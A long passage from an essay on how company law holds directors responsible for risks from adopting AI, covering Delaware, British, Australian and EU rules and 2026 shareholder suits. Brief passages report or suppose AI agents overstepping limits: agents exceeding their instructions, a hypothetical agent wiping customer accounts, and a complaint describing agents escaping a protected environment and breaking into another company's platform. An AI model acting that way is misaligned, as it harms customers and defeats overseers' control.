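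McRitchie also claimed that Meta's board had failed in its oversight, because it had no system for monitoring the damage to investors' portfolios and the newspaper articles were red flags. This claim failed too, because the directors had no duty to protect the portfolios. A developer's warning that AI could harm humanity would meet the same objection if a shareholder used it against an adopter's board.

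### What directors may still choose to do

Directors have wide discretion to prevent harm to outsiders. Laster wrote that they "can and should" consider such harm when deciding what will increase the company's value over the long term, and called the claim that they cannot a caricature. A company that keeps damaging the economy may become a pariah. The DNA company's board could justify paying for the biologists on the ground that laboratories might avoid a supplier with a reputation for careless checks. If the directors honestly believed this, the business judgment rule would protect them even if they were wrong.

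A board would be in a weaker legal position if it recorded in its minutes that the check would never pay for itself and was being bought purely for the public's sake. Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, would protect that board too. In *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), he agrees that courts cannot compel directors to weigh outside harm, but thinks Laster's language is too strict about what directors may choose to do. He argues that boards already run companies to suit diversified investors, for instance by staying in one line of business when a mixture would be safer for someone with all their savings in the company. He would rely on shareholders' votes, not the courts, to restrain a board that went too far. The disagreement will seldom decide a case, since a board with competent lawyers can nearly always find a long-term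 business reason.

A company can also choose to bind its directors to wider interests. Laster suggested charter wording that would make directors serve diversified investors. He also pointed to the public benefit corporation, the form Anthropic uses, in which directors must balance profit against other people's interests. If the DNA company took this form, its board could pay for the biologists without having to claim that they were good for profits.

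Forcing an unwilling board to pay for them would be much harder. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need 2% of the shares. If the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. The statute also protects any informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

### One customer among thousands

The DNA company's own agents would have let the virus out. The fees the company pays the developer raise a different problem, because they help fund more powerful models that might cause a catastrophe somewhere else.

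Suppose the company pays $5 million a year to a developer with revenue of $70 billion, which makes it the source of one part in 14,000 of that revenue. Suppose too that the developer's work carries a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that would cost the world $50 trillion, and that each customer adds to this chance in proportion to its fees. The company's purchase then adds about 1 in 1.4 million to the yearly chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would destroy the company, its own average loss from this added risk is about $3,600 a year. The world's average loss is about $36 million a year, seven times what the company pays for the model.

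A tiny contribution to a catastrophe can therefore cause a lot of expected harm, and dismissing it just because the probability is small is a mistake. But a director who must serve the value of one company has no reason to consider more than the $3,600.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the danger shrinks in proportion when one customer leaves. The developer would probably sell the computing time to somebody else, or replace the lost revenue with money from investors, and build the same model. Customers might slow the developer down by leaving together, but an agreement among competitors to boycott a supplier might break competition law.

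### Britain, Canada and India

Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 explicitly requires directors of British companies to think about outsiders. They must act in the way they honestly consider most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole, and in doing so must have regard to matters that include the long term, the community and the environment. Section 174 adds a duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence.

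ClientEarth, an environmental charity with 27 shares in the oil company Shell, tried to enforce these duties in 2023. It sued eleven directors on Shell's behalf, alleging that their plan to reach net zero emissions by 2050 was unreasonable. Although the environment is on the statutory list, the charity mainly argued that the directors were mismanaging a risk to Shell, not that Shell was harming the world.

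A British shareholder needs the court's permission to continue such a claim, and Trower (2023) refused it in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*. He held that directors decide for themselves how much weight to give each matter on the list, and that a court steps in only if no reasonable director could have reached the same decision. ClientEarth's main witness was one of its own lawyers, who accepted that he had no expertise in climate science or energy prices. His evidence dealt only with climate change and did not explain how the directors had gone wrong in balancing it against everything else. ClientEarth also wanted an order that Shell adopt a lawful climate strategy, but such an order was too vague for a court to supervise.

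Trower inferred from the 27 shares that ClientEarth's real interest was its own policy agenda. The other shareholders had mostly sided with the board. In 2021, 88.4% of votes supported Shell's strategy, and the next year 80% supported a progress report.

A claim that a British board had ignored AI's danger to the public would face most of these obstacles. Directors who discussed the danger and decided that the savings mattered more would have had regard to it, which is all that section 172 requires. An expert's report on what that company's AI agents could do would help the shareholder more than a collection of published warnings.

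Since 2019, Canada's federal corporate statute has listed interests that directors may consider, including those of employees, consumers and the environment. This protects directors who choose to consider these interests but doesn't require any director to do so. India's law goes furthest on paper. Section 166 of its Companies Act 2013 requires directors to act in the best interests of the company, its employees, the shareholders and the community, and for the protection of the environment. But the Act as passed set a maximum fine of 500,000 rupees, a few thousand dollars, and the section gives the community no right to sue.

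*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* compares statutes like these from the point of view of employees whom AI replaces. It finds that employees can almost never enforce the duty, and that public expectations and the company's reputation strongly influence what the duty means in practice. Strangers whom an AI agent injures have weaker ties to the company than its employees do, so they can expect even less from these statutes.

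### Regulation or pressure from investors

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor who studies corporate governance, thinks only governments can handle catastrophic risk from AI. He was writing just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then took him back under pressure from investors, even though the board's job was to make sure the company benefited humanity. According to a December 2023 article in Board Agenda, Tallarita concluded that good corporate governance can help for a time but cannot replace public regulation in the long run. He thought the most promising private approach was to make safety profitable.

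Tallarita was writing about developers. An adopter's directors are even less likely to put humanity first, since nobody has told them to. He feared that by the time an AI system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a developer's board to shut it down, but an adopter's board can reduce its own agents' access on any working day.

Alternatively, large diversified investors could press boards to act. They would bear much of the $65 billion loss in the DNA example, so they have a financial reason to want the biologists. They might also overcome the problem of small contributions, because a fund with shares in thousands of adopters can ask all of them for the same precaution. Five institutions alone held 28% of Meta's publicly traded shares in 2023.

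But these investors' interests only partly match the public's. Gordon notes that they encourage each company to take more risk, much as Allen reasoned in *Caremark*, so a fund might well urge boards to adopt AI faster. These funds also own shares in AI developers such as Google's parent, Alphabet. Gordon also doubts that the harms McRitchie described, such as misinformation and damage to teenagers' social lives, much affect the rest of an investor's portfolio. Investor pressure to prevent harm is most plausible for events such as a pandemic or a long power failure, which would hit nearly every company at once.

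Tallarita has the better argument about society-wide catastrophe. A statute binds every customer, so no board has to worry that a competitor will skip the precaution. It also makes avoiding harm to outsiders a legal duty, which Delaware directors may not trade against profit. If enough investors wanted to, they could still get boards to take cheap precautions before legislators act.

### How shareholders have voted on AI

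So far, few shareholders seem to want to press boards about AI. They can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, though the result usually does not bind the board. In June 2026, shareholders rejected such proposals at two companies that use AI heavily. Walmart's shareholders voted down a request for a report on how AI affects workers' well-being (ARY News, *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report*, 2026). Shareholders of Shopify, the Canadian e-commerce company, voted down a proposal for a policy on responsible AI, which the board had called a "solution in search of a problem" (McLauchlan, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*, 2026).

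Neither proposal was about catastrophe, and the results are weak evidence of what outside investors think. The Walton family owns more than 40% of Walmart, and Shopify's founder has about 40% of its votes, so a proposal that the family or founder opposes needs support from nearly all the other shareholders.

Support for environmental and social proposals is also low across the wider market. It fell from an average of 19.7% in 2024 to 14.8% in 2025, according to Alliance Advisors' *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, which excludes proposals from conservative campaigners. Ballotpedia's *No ESG-related shareholder proposals pass in 2026 proxy season* puts average support for proposals favouring environmental, social and governance measures at about 13.3% up to the end of May 2026. Average support for proposals of all kinds was higher, at 27.9% for the year, according to Randall (2026) in *Shareholder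 support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*.

Shareholders are also finding it harder to get a proposal onto the ballot. In the 2026 season the SEC's staff largely stopped reviewing companies' reasons for leaving proposals out, and submissions fell from 951 to about 789, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Amazon sought to exclude seven proposals that year, and none reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*. Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reports that the SEC is preparing to return the subject to the states. Investor advocates fear that Delaware, Texas and others will then compete to offer companies the weakest rules. McRitchie, the plaintiff in the Meta case, is among those lobbying Congress against the change (*Lobby Day*, 2026).

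## Star Entertainment: countries where carelessness can be enough

In Australia, the companies regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can sue directors itself rather than leaving it to shareholders, and it only has to prove that the directors were careless. In December 2022 it sued eleven current and former directors and officers of the casino group Star Entertainment over their handling of money-laundering risks. According to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Federal Court Star Entertainment judgment* (2026), this was the first case against a board for careless oversight of a non-financial risk.

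### Section 180 and the Centro accounts

Section 180(1) of Australia's Corporations Act 2001 requires directors and officers to use the care and diligence of a reasonable person with the same office and responsibilities at a company in the same circumstances. Seah and Marazita, in *ASIC v Bekier (Liability Judgment) [2026] FCA 196*, infer from the Star case that a court may expect more of directors in a high-risk industry. Australian law also forbids a company from releasing its directors from liability to it, so they cannot rely on an exculpation clause as Delaware directors do.

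Under the Act, a court weighs the likely benefits of the company's conduct against the risks that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* explains that directors are required to act only if the risks outweigh the benefits, and then only as far as is practicable. Section 180(2) adds a business judgment rule protecting informed, disinterested decisions that directors make in good faith and rationally believe are best for the company.

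The leading case on what directors must read is *ASIC v Healey* (2011), about the shopping-centre group Centro. Its directors approved accounts for 2007 that listed about A$2 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. The accounts also left out US$1.75 billion of guarantees the group gave after the year ended. Managers had prepared the accounts, PricewaterhouseCoopers had audited them, and nobody accused the directors of dishonesty.

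Justice John Middleton still held that the directors had breached section 180. They knew about the debts, or should have, so they would have seen that the accounts were wrong if they had read them carefully. Directors can let others prepare the accounts, but they must read and understand the accounts themselves before approving them. Middleton did not accept that they had too much to read, because a board can control how much paper it receives. But the non-executive directors (those who were not also managers) paid no fine, and the former chief executive paid only A$30,000.

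Centro's directors could have found the mistake by comparing the accounts with what they already knew. Directors who read a paper about an AI agent have much less to compare it with. They can still notice if the paper gives no error rate or mentions only the developer's tests.

### What Star's managers knew

Casinos used junket operators to bring in rich gamblers, often from overseas. Suncity was Star's largest junket operator, and its annual turnover at Star rose from A$2.1 billion to A$5.9 billion between the 2017 and 2019 financial years, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). Star gave Suncity a private gaming room called Salon 95.

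Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Star Decision* recounts the warnings in full. In May 2018 Matthias Bekier, the chief executive, received an email about people in Salon 95 swapping cash for chips and producing large quantities of cash. Star wrote warning letters to Suncity and introduced new procedures. Also in May 2018, the consultants KPMG rated Star's money-laundering risk as high and found that the company had no documented assessment of the risk from junkets. In June 2019 Paula Martin, the company secretary and chief lawyer, received a report in which the Hong Kong Jockey Club wrote that Suncity "clearly involves a number of criminal enterprises".

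Star also misled its bank, National Australia Bank. China UnionPay did not allow people to use its cards for gambling, but Star's customers used them to withdraw more than A$900 million from the bank's cash machines between 2013 and 2019. When the bank asked what the money was for, Star mentioned hotels, restaurants and tourism but not gambling.

### What reached the board

The non-executive directors heard very little of this. They received a summary of KPMG's work that left out the main faults it had found and said management had agreed on a response to each recommendation. A long 2019 paper made only a subtle reference to compliance "concerns" in Salon 95. When the board asked about press reports of crime at Crown, a rival casino company, Martin removed information about Suncity from a colleague's draft answer. She never sent the directors the Jockey Club's report.

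They did receive one warning, in a 235-page set of papers in December 2017. An appendix contained a background check on another junket operator, Sixin Qin, which noted that the Chinese authorities had reportedly detained him in 2012 over alleged money laundering. The paper in front of the appendix did not mention the detention.

ASIC argued that the directors should have asked harder questions when they raised the credit limits of Qin and Suncity in November 2017 and February 2018. They approved both increases in writing, without a meeting. The directors could point to two favourable outside reviews. A December 2016 report for the casino regulator had found Star's controls adequate, and a 2017 check by Australia's financial-crime agency had also gone well.

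### Why the executives lost and the directors won

Justice Michael Lee decided *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026) in March 2026. *ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026) reports that he found breaches on four of the seven matters ASIC alleged against Bekier and on all three it alleged against Martin. Both had failed to tell the board about serious risks or to deal properly with risks they knew about.

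Bekier tried to rely on the business judgment rule over the junkets. Lee rejected this because Bekier himself gave evidence that he had not considered the matter, so he had made no decision for the rule to protect. Martin argued that she reported to the chief executive and that informing the board was his job. Lee answered that she owed her duty to Star and could speak directly to its chairman. He did not think a reasonable chief lawyer had to recommend dropping the junkets, but she did have to tell the board what she knew.

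ASIC lost against all seven non-executive directors. Lee held that directors may rely on managers without checking their work, unless they know, or would have known if they had been careful, something that would make a careful director suspicious. A credit increase for a long-standing customer gave them no reason to start a new inquiry into the customer's character. He also thought that parts of ASIC's case depended on hindsight, such as the claim that the directors should have seen a threat to Star's casino licences. The New South Wales regulator did suspend the Sydney licence in October 2022, but more than four years after the credit decisions.

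ASIC made its task harder by suing both the executives and the board, because it had to argue that the executives kept crucial facts from the board and also that the board should have acted on them. The Teligent case in Delaware had the same tension, and the red-flags claim failed there too. Teligent's directors still faced a claim over the lack of a reporting system, whereas Star's board had outside reviews and regular reports, however poor.

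Lee wrote that the minutes disclosed "little by way of sustained scrutiny" where risks were obvious, and he refused to accept that the papers were too long to read. He complained that board papers had come to resemble "an electronic publishing project", a phrase quoted in the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *AI and board reporting*. He saw nothing wrong in principle with using AI to summarise board papers, but thought that companies should have a policy on it and that directors must still read the papers and judge for themselves.

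The financial consequences fell on the executives, as ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026) sets out:

| Executive | Penalty | Ban from managing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bekier, chief executive | A$700,000 | Six years |
| Paula Martin, chief legal and risk officer | A$400,000 | Seven years |
| Gregory Hawkins, chief casino officer | A$180,000 | 18 months |
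| Harry Theodore, chief financial officer | A$60,000 | Nine months |

Hawkins and Theodore admitted their breaches before the trial. Bekier and Martin must also pay 45% of ASIC's costs. They appealed on 14 July 2026. ASIC has said it will not appeal over the non-executive directors.

At a company that adopts frontier AI, Martin's counterpart may be a technology or risk officer who receives the developer's security notices and the results of the company's own tests. If that officer cuts an alarming test result from the board's papers, Star suggests that an Australian court would blame the officer much more readily than the directors.

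### From the company's breach to its directors

ASIC often sues a director only after showing that the company itself broke a law, an approach lawyers call "stepping stones". ASIC must then prove that a careful director would have foreseen the harm the breach could do to the company, through fines, lawsuits or a lost licence, and would have tried to prevent it.

Emmanuel and Julie Cassimatis ran Storm Financial, which put retired people with few assets into the same heavily debt-funded investments as its other clients. The Federal Court held in 2016 that the advice broke the law and that the couple had breached section 180 by exposing Storm to the consequences. It made no difference that they owned the company. The court later fined each of them A$70,000 and banned them from managing companies for seven years. Mallesons' *Oversight* (2026), a digest of cases against directors, includes a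 more recent case in which the managing director of the payments company iSignthis received a A$1 million penalty and a six-year ban for exposing the company to liability.

The first step is easier in Australia than it was against SolarWinds in Delaware, where the shareholders could not identify a law that weak cybersecurity had broken. Australian financial firms need a licence, which requires them to do everything necessary to provide their services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026), a bond broker admitted that its poor defences against a cyberattack had breached its licence obligations. It paid A$2.5 million, the first civil penalty of its kind, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *First ASIC Penalty For Cybersecurity Failures*. ASIC sued the company and not its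 directors, but an admission like FIIG's could be the first step in a case against directors. A licensed firm whose AI agent mistreats clients may also breach its licence obligations.

ASIC's case in *Star* did not depend on the company having broken a law, and ASIC never made the company a defendant. An Australian director can therefore be liable for mishandling a business risk, which no Delaware court had allowed by 2022.

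Section 180 still protects the company, not the public. If an AI agent injures a stranger, the injury counts against the directors because of the harm it may do to the company. The problem of the $5 billion company that does $100 billion of damage therefore remains.

### The EU's rules for the management body

Company law in the European Union is mostly national, but two EU laws make boards responsible for technology in particular industries. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 5 gives the management body, which usually means the board, final responsibility for the firm's technology risk. Its members must:

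- approve, oversee and regularly review the firm's arrangements for managing that risk, including its policy on technology suppliers;
- provide an adequate budget;
- set up channels that tell them about supplier contracts, planned changes to those services and major incidents;
- keep their own knowledge up to date, with regular training.

A model that a bank uses through a developer's servers would almost certainly count as a technology service under DORA. The bank remains fully responsible when it buys such a service, and it needs an exit plan if the service supports a critical function. Unlike Delaware law, DORA also specifies much of the design of the board's reporting system.

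The NIS2 directive covers essential services such as electricity, transport, water and hospitals, along with many manufacturers and digital businesses. Under Article 20, national laws must require management bodies to approve and oversee their company's cybersecurity measures and to take training. Those laws must also allow members of these bodies to be held liable when the company breaches its cybersecurity obligations. NIS2 is narrower than DORA in a way that matters for AI, because it clearly covers an agent that lets an intruder into a hospital's network but probably not one that merely gives a doctor bad advice.

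DORA and NIS2 also differ in their sanctions. DORA requires each country to let its supervisors penalise firms, as well as individual members of the management body where national law makes them responsible, but it sets no amounts. NIS2 requires maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for essential companies, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for companies in the second tier. If an essential company ignores repeated orders, the authorities can seek a temporary ban on its chief executive.

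Neither law appears to have led to a published penalty against an individual director yet. NIS2 started slowly because most countries missed the October 2024 deadline for writing it into national law. In May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of them, and Germany's law took effect only that December. For now, the demands that supervisors make of boards are better evidence of what the rules mean in practice than penalties are.

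### What supervisors told boards in 2026

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, came closest to describing the problem an adopter faces. It studied a group of large firms in late 2025 and wrote to the whole industry about the results on 30 April 2026 (APRA, 2026). Boards were keen on AI's benefits, but many still lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management about its risks. APRA also saw "an overreliance on vendor presentations and summaries", and too little attention to AI's unpredictable behaviour or the possible effects on critical operations. Some firms depended on one supplier for many uses of AI, and few had tested how they would replace it.

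APRA expects boards to understand AI well enough to set a strategy and question it, and to decide in advance what will trigger action if a system goes wrong. It threatened enforcement against firms that fail to control the risks. But it also warned that firms could fall behind by not adopting AI, so a board cannot satisfy APRA just by refusing to use it.

A week later ASIC (2026) wrote to licensed firms and their directors about cyberattacks. It told boards not to rely only on assurances, and asked for evidence such as test results, audit findings and independent checks. It also asked firms to put the letter before their boards for discussion. A director whose board discussed it would have trouble arguing later that the risk was unforeseeable.

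European supervisors also concentrated on attackers who use frontier AI. On 7 July, Claudia Buch, who chairs the European Central Bank's supervisory board, wrote to the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), placed the main responsibility on banks' management bodies and asked for an action plan by 31 October. On 31 July, the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets (the ESAs) issued *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (ESAs, 2026), which suggests that management bodies move from periodic oversight to "continuous, informed" engagement. Both documents ask firms to review their risk limits in light of their own use of frontier models as well as other people's.

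These letters have less legal force than their tone suggests. The ESAs describe their examples as illustrations, not new requirements. In Britain, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury wrote in May that boards should have "sufficient understanding of frontier AI risks", but added that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. No supervisor told boards to stop using frontier AI, and none treated extinction as a risk for a bank's directors to manage.

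Their effect on directors is more likely to be indirect. Under section 180, the test is what a reasonable director would have foreseen and done, and a letter from the director's own regulator is good evidence of both. It also bears much more directly on the company than a sentence in a developer's prospectus. Developers' warnings can still influence boards. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), which draws on nine meetings with more than 380 financial firms and suppliers, reports that many participants had seen their boards take more interest in the threat after Anthropic published a blog post about the risks of its Mythos model.

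### Ten minutes on the agenda

Suppose a bank with two million customers wants an AI agent to freeze accounts it flags for suspected fraud. The developer's salesperson shows the board slides for ten minutes, and the directors approve the agent without asking a question. None of them has read the appendix to their board papers, which reports a trial where the agent wrongly froze 1 account in 400 each month. In the first month, the agent freezes the accounts of 5,000 innocent customers (2,000,000 ÷ 400). Some miss their rent, and the bank pays $30 million in compensation.

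In Delaware, the directors would closely resemble Trans Union's, and a court might find them grossly negligent. If the company had the usual exculpation clause, though, they would pay damages only if a shareholder proved bad faith, which is difficult when the directors never learned of the error rate. The claim would be stronger if they had also failed to arrange for any reports on the agent once it was running.

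In Australia, ASIC could sue without proving that anyone knew about the error rate. The directors would answer that they relied on managers who had tested and recommended the agent, and that nothing had made them suspicious. That defence worked for Star's board, which also had a worrying document in an appendix. But Star's directors were extending credit to established customers after two favourable outside reviews, while the bank's directors relied on a seller's word when they gave its new software power over two million accounts. APRA had criticised that habit. ASIC would have a reasonable but uncertain case. Any penalty would go to the government, and the bank could sue the directors separately for its $30 million.

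Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would go further. They argue that a director need only foresee the kind of harm, and not exactly how it will happen. Since AI agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, an agent's unpredictability is itself a foreseeable risk. A responsible director could therefore not approve one without limits on its authority and a way to switch it off. The reasoning is persuasive for a board that is deciding whether to deploy an agent. It is less so for agents that staff use without permission, which the article says directors ought to know about, because Lee cleared directors who had not been told what their managers knew. (The article also promotes a technical system for imposing such limits.)

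In the EU, the bank's supervisor could have stepped in before any customer lost access to an account. A short presentation does not by itself breach DORA, but the supervisor would ask whether the directors had the training to understand it, whether the contract fitted the supplier policy they had approved, and how they were supposed to learn that accounts had been wrongly frozen. Whether the directors must compensate the bank depends on national law. In Germany, for instance, carelessness is enough to make them liable, and they must prove they took proper care.

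Small changes to the facts would alter these results:

| Change in the facts | Delaware | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology chief removed the trial results from the papers | The officer is exposed; the directors are safe unless they had no reporting system | The officer is probably liable, and the directors probably are not, as in *Star* | The supervisor asks why the board had no other source of information |
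| An independent tester had approved the agent, and the directors questioned the tester for an hour | The business judgment rule protects the directors | The directors have a strong defence even though customers suffered | The directors are in a good position if they also monitor the agent |
| The directors read the results, knew that such freezes were illegal, and went ahead to save money | The directors acted in bad faith and can owe damages | The directors breached their duty of care and probably their duty of good faith | The supervisor has grounds for a heavier penalty, and the bank can claim damages under national law |

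## The first shareholder suits over AI, and who would pay

Shareholders are much more likely than a regulator like ASIC to sue an American board. By late November 2026 they had filed several suits over AI, but none had reached a verdict.

There are two kinds of suit. In a suit over false statements, investors say the company misled them and they overpaid for its shares, and they keep any money they win for their losses. A suit over oversight is derivative, meaning that shareholders bring it on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company. A company that adopts AI can lose a suit over false statements even if the AI works well and breaks no law, because investors only have to show that the company misdescribed what the AI was doing.

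| Suit | Where and when | Kind | Main allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nixon v. CVS Health* | Federal court, New York, 2024 | False statements | CVS hid how much of its success came from using AI to refuse care | Partly allowed in August 2026 |
| *Stewart v. Alphabet* | Federal court, California, October 2026 | False statements | Alphabet knew its Gemini 3.5 Pro model would be late | No ruling reported |
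| UnitedHealth directors | Federal court, Minnesota, expanded in August 2026 | Oversight | The board ignored illegal refusals of care and weak data security | No ruling reported |
| *Rosen v. Pichai* (Alphabet) | Federal court, California, November 2026 | Mainly oversight | The board let Google train AI on pirated works and people's voices | No ruling reported |
| *Schnipper v. Huang* (Nvidia) | Federal court, California, November 2026 | Both | The board misled investors about a customer | No ruling reported |

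### CVS: misdescribing what the AI did

CVS, an AI adopter, sells Medicare Advantage plans, and investors say it used algorithms to reject expensive requests for care after a hospital stay. Their lawyers, BFA (2026), quote Judge Margaret Garnett's finding that prior approvals and automated reviews had produced "a whopping $1.1 billion in savings". CVS had told investors that its results came from other things, such as strong underlying performance. *Insurer Says COVID Fallout, Not AI Scheme, Behind Securities’ Class Allegations* (Mealey's, 2025) reports the company's response that the after-effects of the pandemic explain both the refusals and the results.

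On 27 August Garnett dismissed part of the suit but allowed the claims over what Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* calls "actionable half-truths". A company need not tell investors everything about its AI, but if it explains why profits rose, it cannot omit a reason worth $1.1 billion. The two sides must now exchange evidence.

The suit is against CVS and some of its executives, and is not about whether the board supervised the algorithms. But the investors' amended complaint, filed by BFA (2025), alleges that the algorithms denied treatment that CVS had a legal duty to provide. If that is true, a shareholder could bring an oversight claim against CVS's directors, like the one UnitedHealth's directors already face. No oversight suit against an adopter appears to have been filed since UnitedHealth's.

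### Alphabet: red flags about training data

Phil Rosen, an Alphabet shareholder, sued thirteen of the company's directors and officers on 11 November. In a 74-page complaint, he alleges that they let Google build its AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices while calling the work responsible, according to *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026). Rosen wants damages for Alphabet, the return of executives' pay and better board oversight of compliance with copyright and privacy law. He also makes a claim that is essentially about false statements, arguing that the market did not know about the legal risk and that Alphabet therefore overpaid when it spent $169.6 billion on its own shares.

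Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* calls the alleged result a "tidal wave of litigation". The earlier lawsuits are also Rosen's main evidence that the directors had a warning. Bot Mutiny's *Rosen v. Pichai* (2026) lists several, including copyright suits against Google from 2023 and 2024 and a privacy case that Google settled for $100 million. The complaint also cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

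The suits against Google are much better warnings than the newspaper columns in *Citigroup*, because they accuse Google itself of breaking particular laws. Anthropic's settlement is weaker evidence because it involved a different company, like the other banks' overdraft settlements in the Regions case. Alphabet's directors can also say that a lawsuit is only an accusation and that their lawyers thought the training was lawful. If they did get that advice, their position would be much like that of TransUnion's board.

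Rosen will find it harder to show what the directors knew. He wrote that his allegations about other people rest on his lawyers' investigation, and that he expects to find more support for them in discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence. But a derivative suit normally has to survive a motion to dismiss before discovery begins.

Shareholders have brought similar suits over AI training against the leaders of Apple and Nvidia, as Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* and World IP Review's *Nvidia faces shareholder suit over AI training and ‘fraudulent scheme’* report. The theory hardly applies to a company that buys a finished model, unless the company then trains it on other people's work.

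Alphabet also faces a suit alleging false statements to investors. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May and June 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June. Investors who bought shares between 19 May and 16 July say he failed to disclose disappointing training results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing* (2026). They don't need to allege anything about how the board supervised the model. A company that promised investors a date for replacing its call centre with AI agents could face the same kind of claim.

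### Nvidia: a theory no court has tested

Lawyers and commentators often say that a board has an oversight problem long before a judge has considered the matter. Tian (2026), writing with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, argued on 11 November in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* that Nvidia's directors had missed blatant red flags. Their argument concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia's chips. From October 2025 onwards, press reports said Megaspeed was suspected of helping China evade American export controls. Nvidia said a review had found no evidence of this. Tian and Sonnenfeld ask who carried out the review, whether the reviewers reported to independent directors, and whether the board ever discussed Megaspeed.

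Those are sensible questions. Because export controls are law, the theory also avoids the difficulty that defeated SolarWinds's shareholders. But Tian goes too far in saying that a board cannot simply trust management even about risks that nobody could have foreseen. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers, and a director cannot consciously ignore something unforeseeable. To support the theory, shareholders would need a board paper showing what the directors heard about Megaspeed, or minutes showing that they heard nothing.

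A week later Steve Schnipper, a shareholder, sued Nvidia's current and former directors and its former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges breaches of duty and misleading statements, and draws on a separate suit by investors. The case is about a customer and a chief executive, so it would be much the same if Nvidia made some other product instead of the chips that run much of the world's AI.

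### No shareholder suit rests on catastrophic risk

None of these shareholder suits alleges that directors breached their duties by ignoring a risk of catastrophe. Shareholders need a loss to sue over, such as a fine, a settlement or a fall in the share price, and there has been no catastrophe to cause one.

In November four non-profits, rather than shareholders, brought a case centred on catastrophe against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They sued in a San Francisco state court under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the developers' warnings, including Anthropic's doubt that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst AI incident. It also describes hundreds of AI agents that escaped a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI in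 July and broke into another company's online platform.

The non-profits aren't shareholders. They want court orders rather than damages, and they have not sued any adopter. But if a court ordered the developers to restrict or withdraw their models, adopters would lose a supplier, and their boards can plan for that risk.

### Meta: a trial that ended on its second day

The few oversight suits that survive a motion to dismiss usually end in a settlement. The largest recent example followed the discovery that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Facebook, now Meta, paid a $5 billion penalty to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. Shareholders alleged that the company's leaders had knowingly let it break a 2012 privacy agreement with the commission. They wanted Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers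 to repay Meta more than $8 billion.

The trial opened before McCormick in the Court of Chancery on 16 July 2025. The parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg had testified. That November they disclosed that the settlement was for $190 million and some changes to how Meta is governed. Meta stood to recover about 2% of what the shareholders had asked for, and McCormick never decided whether anyone had acted in bad faith.

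Suits over false statements also tend to settle, but slowly. In November 2026, investors asked a court to approve a $290 million settlement with Nvidia and Huang, according to *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers, BLB&G. The settlement covers people who bought shares in 2017 and 2018.

### Delaware's 2025 amendments

Before suing, a careful shareholder uses section 220 of Delaware's corporation law to ask for the company's records. Boeing's shareholders obtained some 630,000 pages this way before their first suit. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the right. A shareholder must now describe the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity", and each record must relate specifically to that purpose. The law lists the records a company has to produce, including board and committee minutes, the materials the directors received, and their independence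 questionnaires. A shareholder who wants other records must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

The change weakens claims against officers who knew of an AI's dangers more than claims that the board failed to monitor them. Suppose an agent wipes a company's customer accounts after its engineers had warned one another about this in emails for months. If the agent never appears in the board's minutes, a shareholder can still allege that the board had no reporting system, as Marchand did against Blue Bell. But the emails, which might show that the technology chief hid the danger, are not on the list. Neither are the agent's logs, unless somebody gave them to the board.

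Courts still enforce what is left of the right. On 6 August 2026, a Court of Chancery magistrate found that shareholders of the software company Dayforce had a credible basis to investigate how its board approved a merger, Mondaq's *Another Minute About Minutes* reports.

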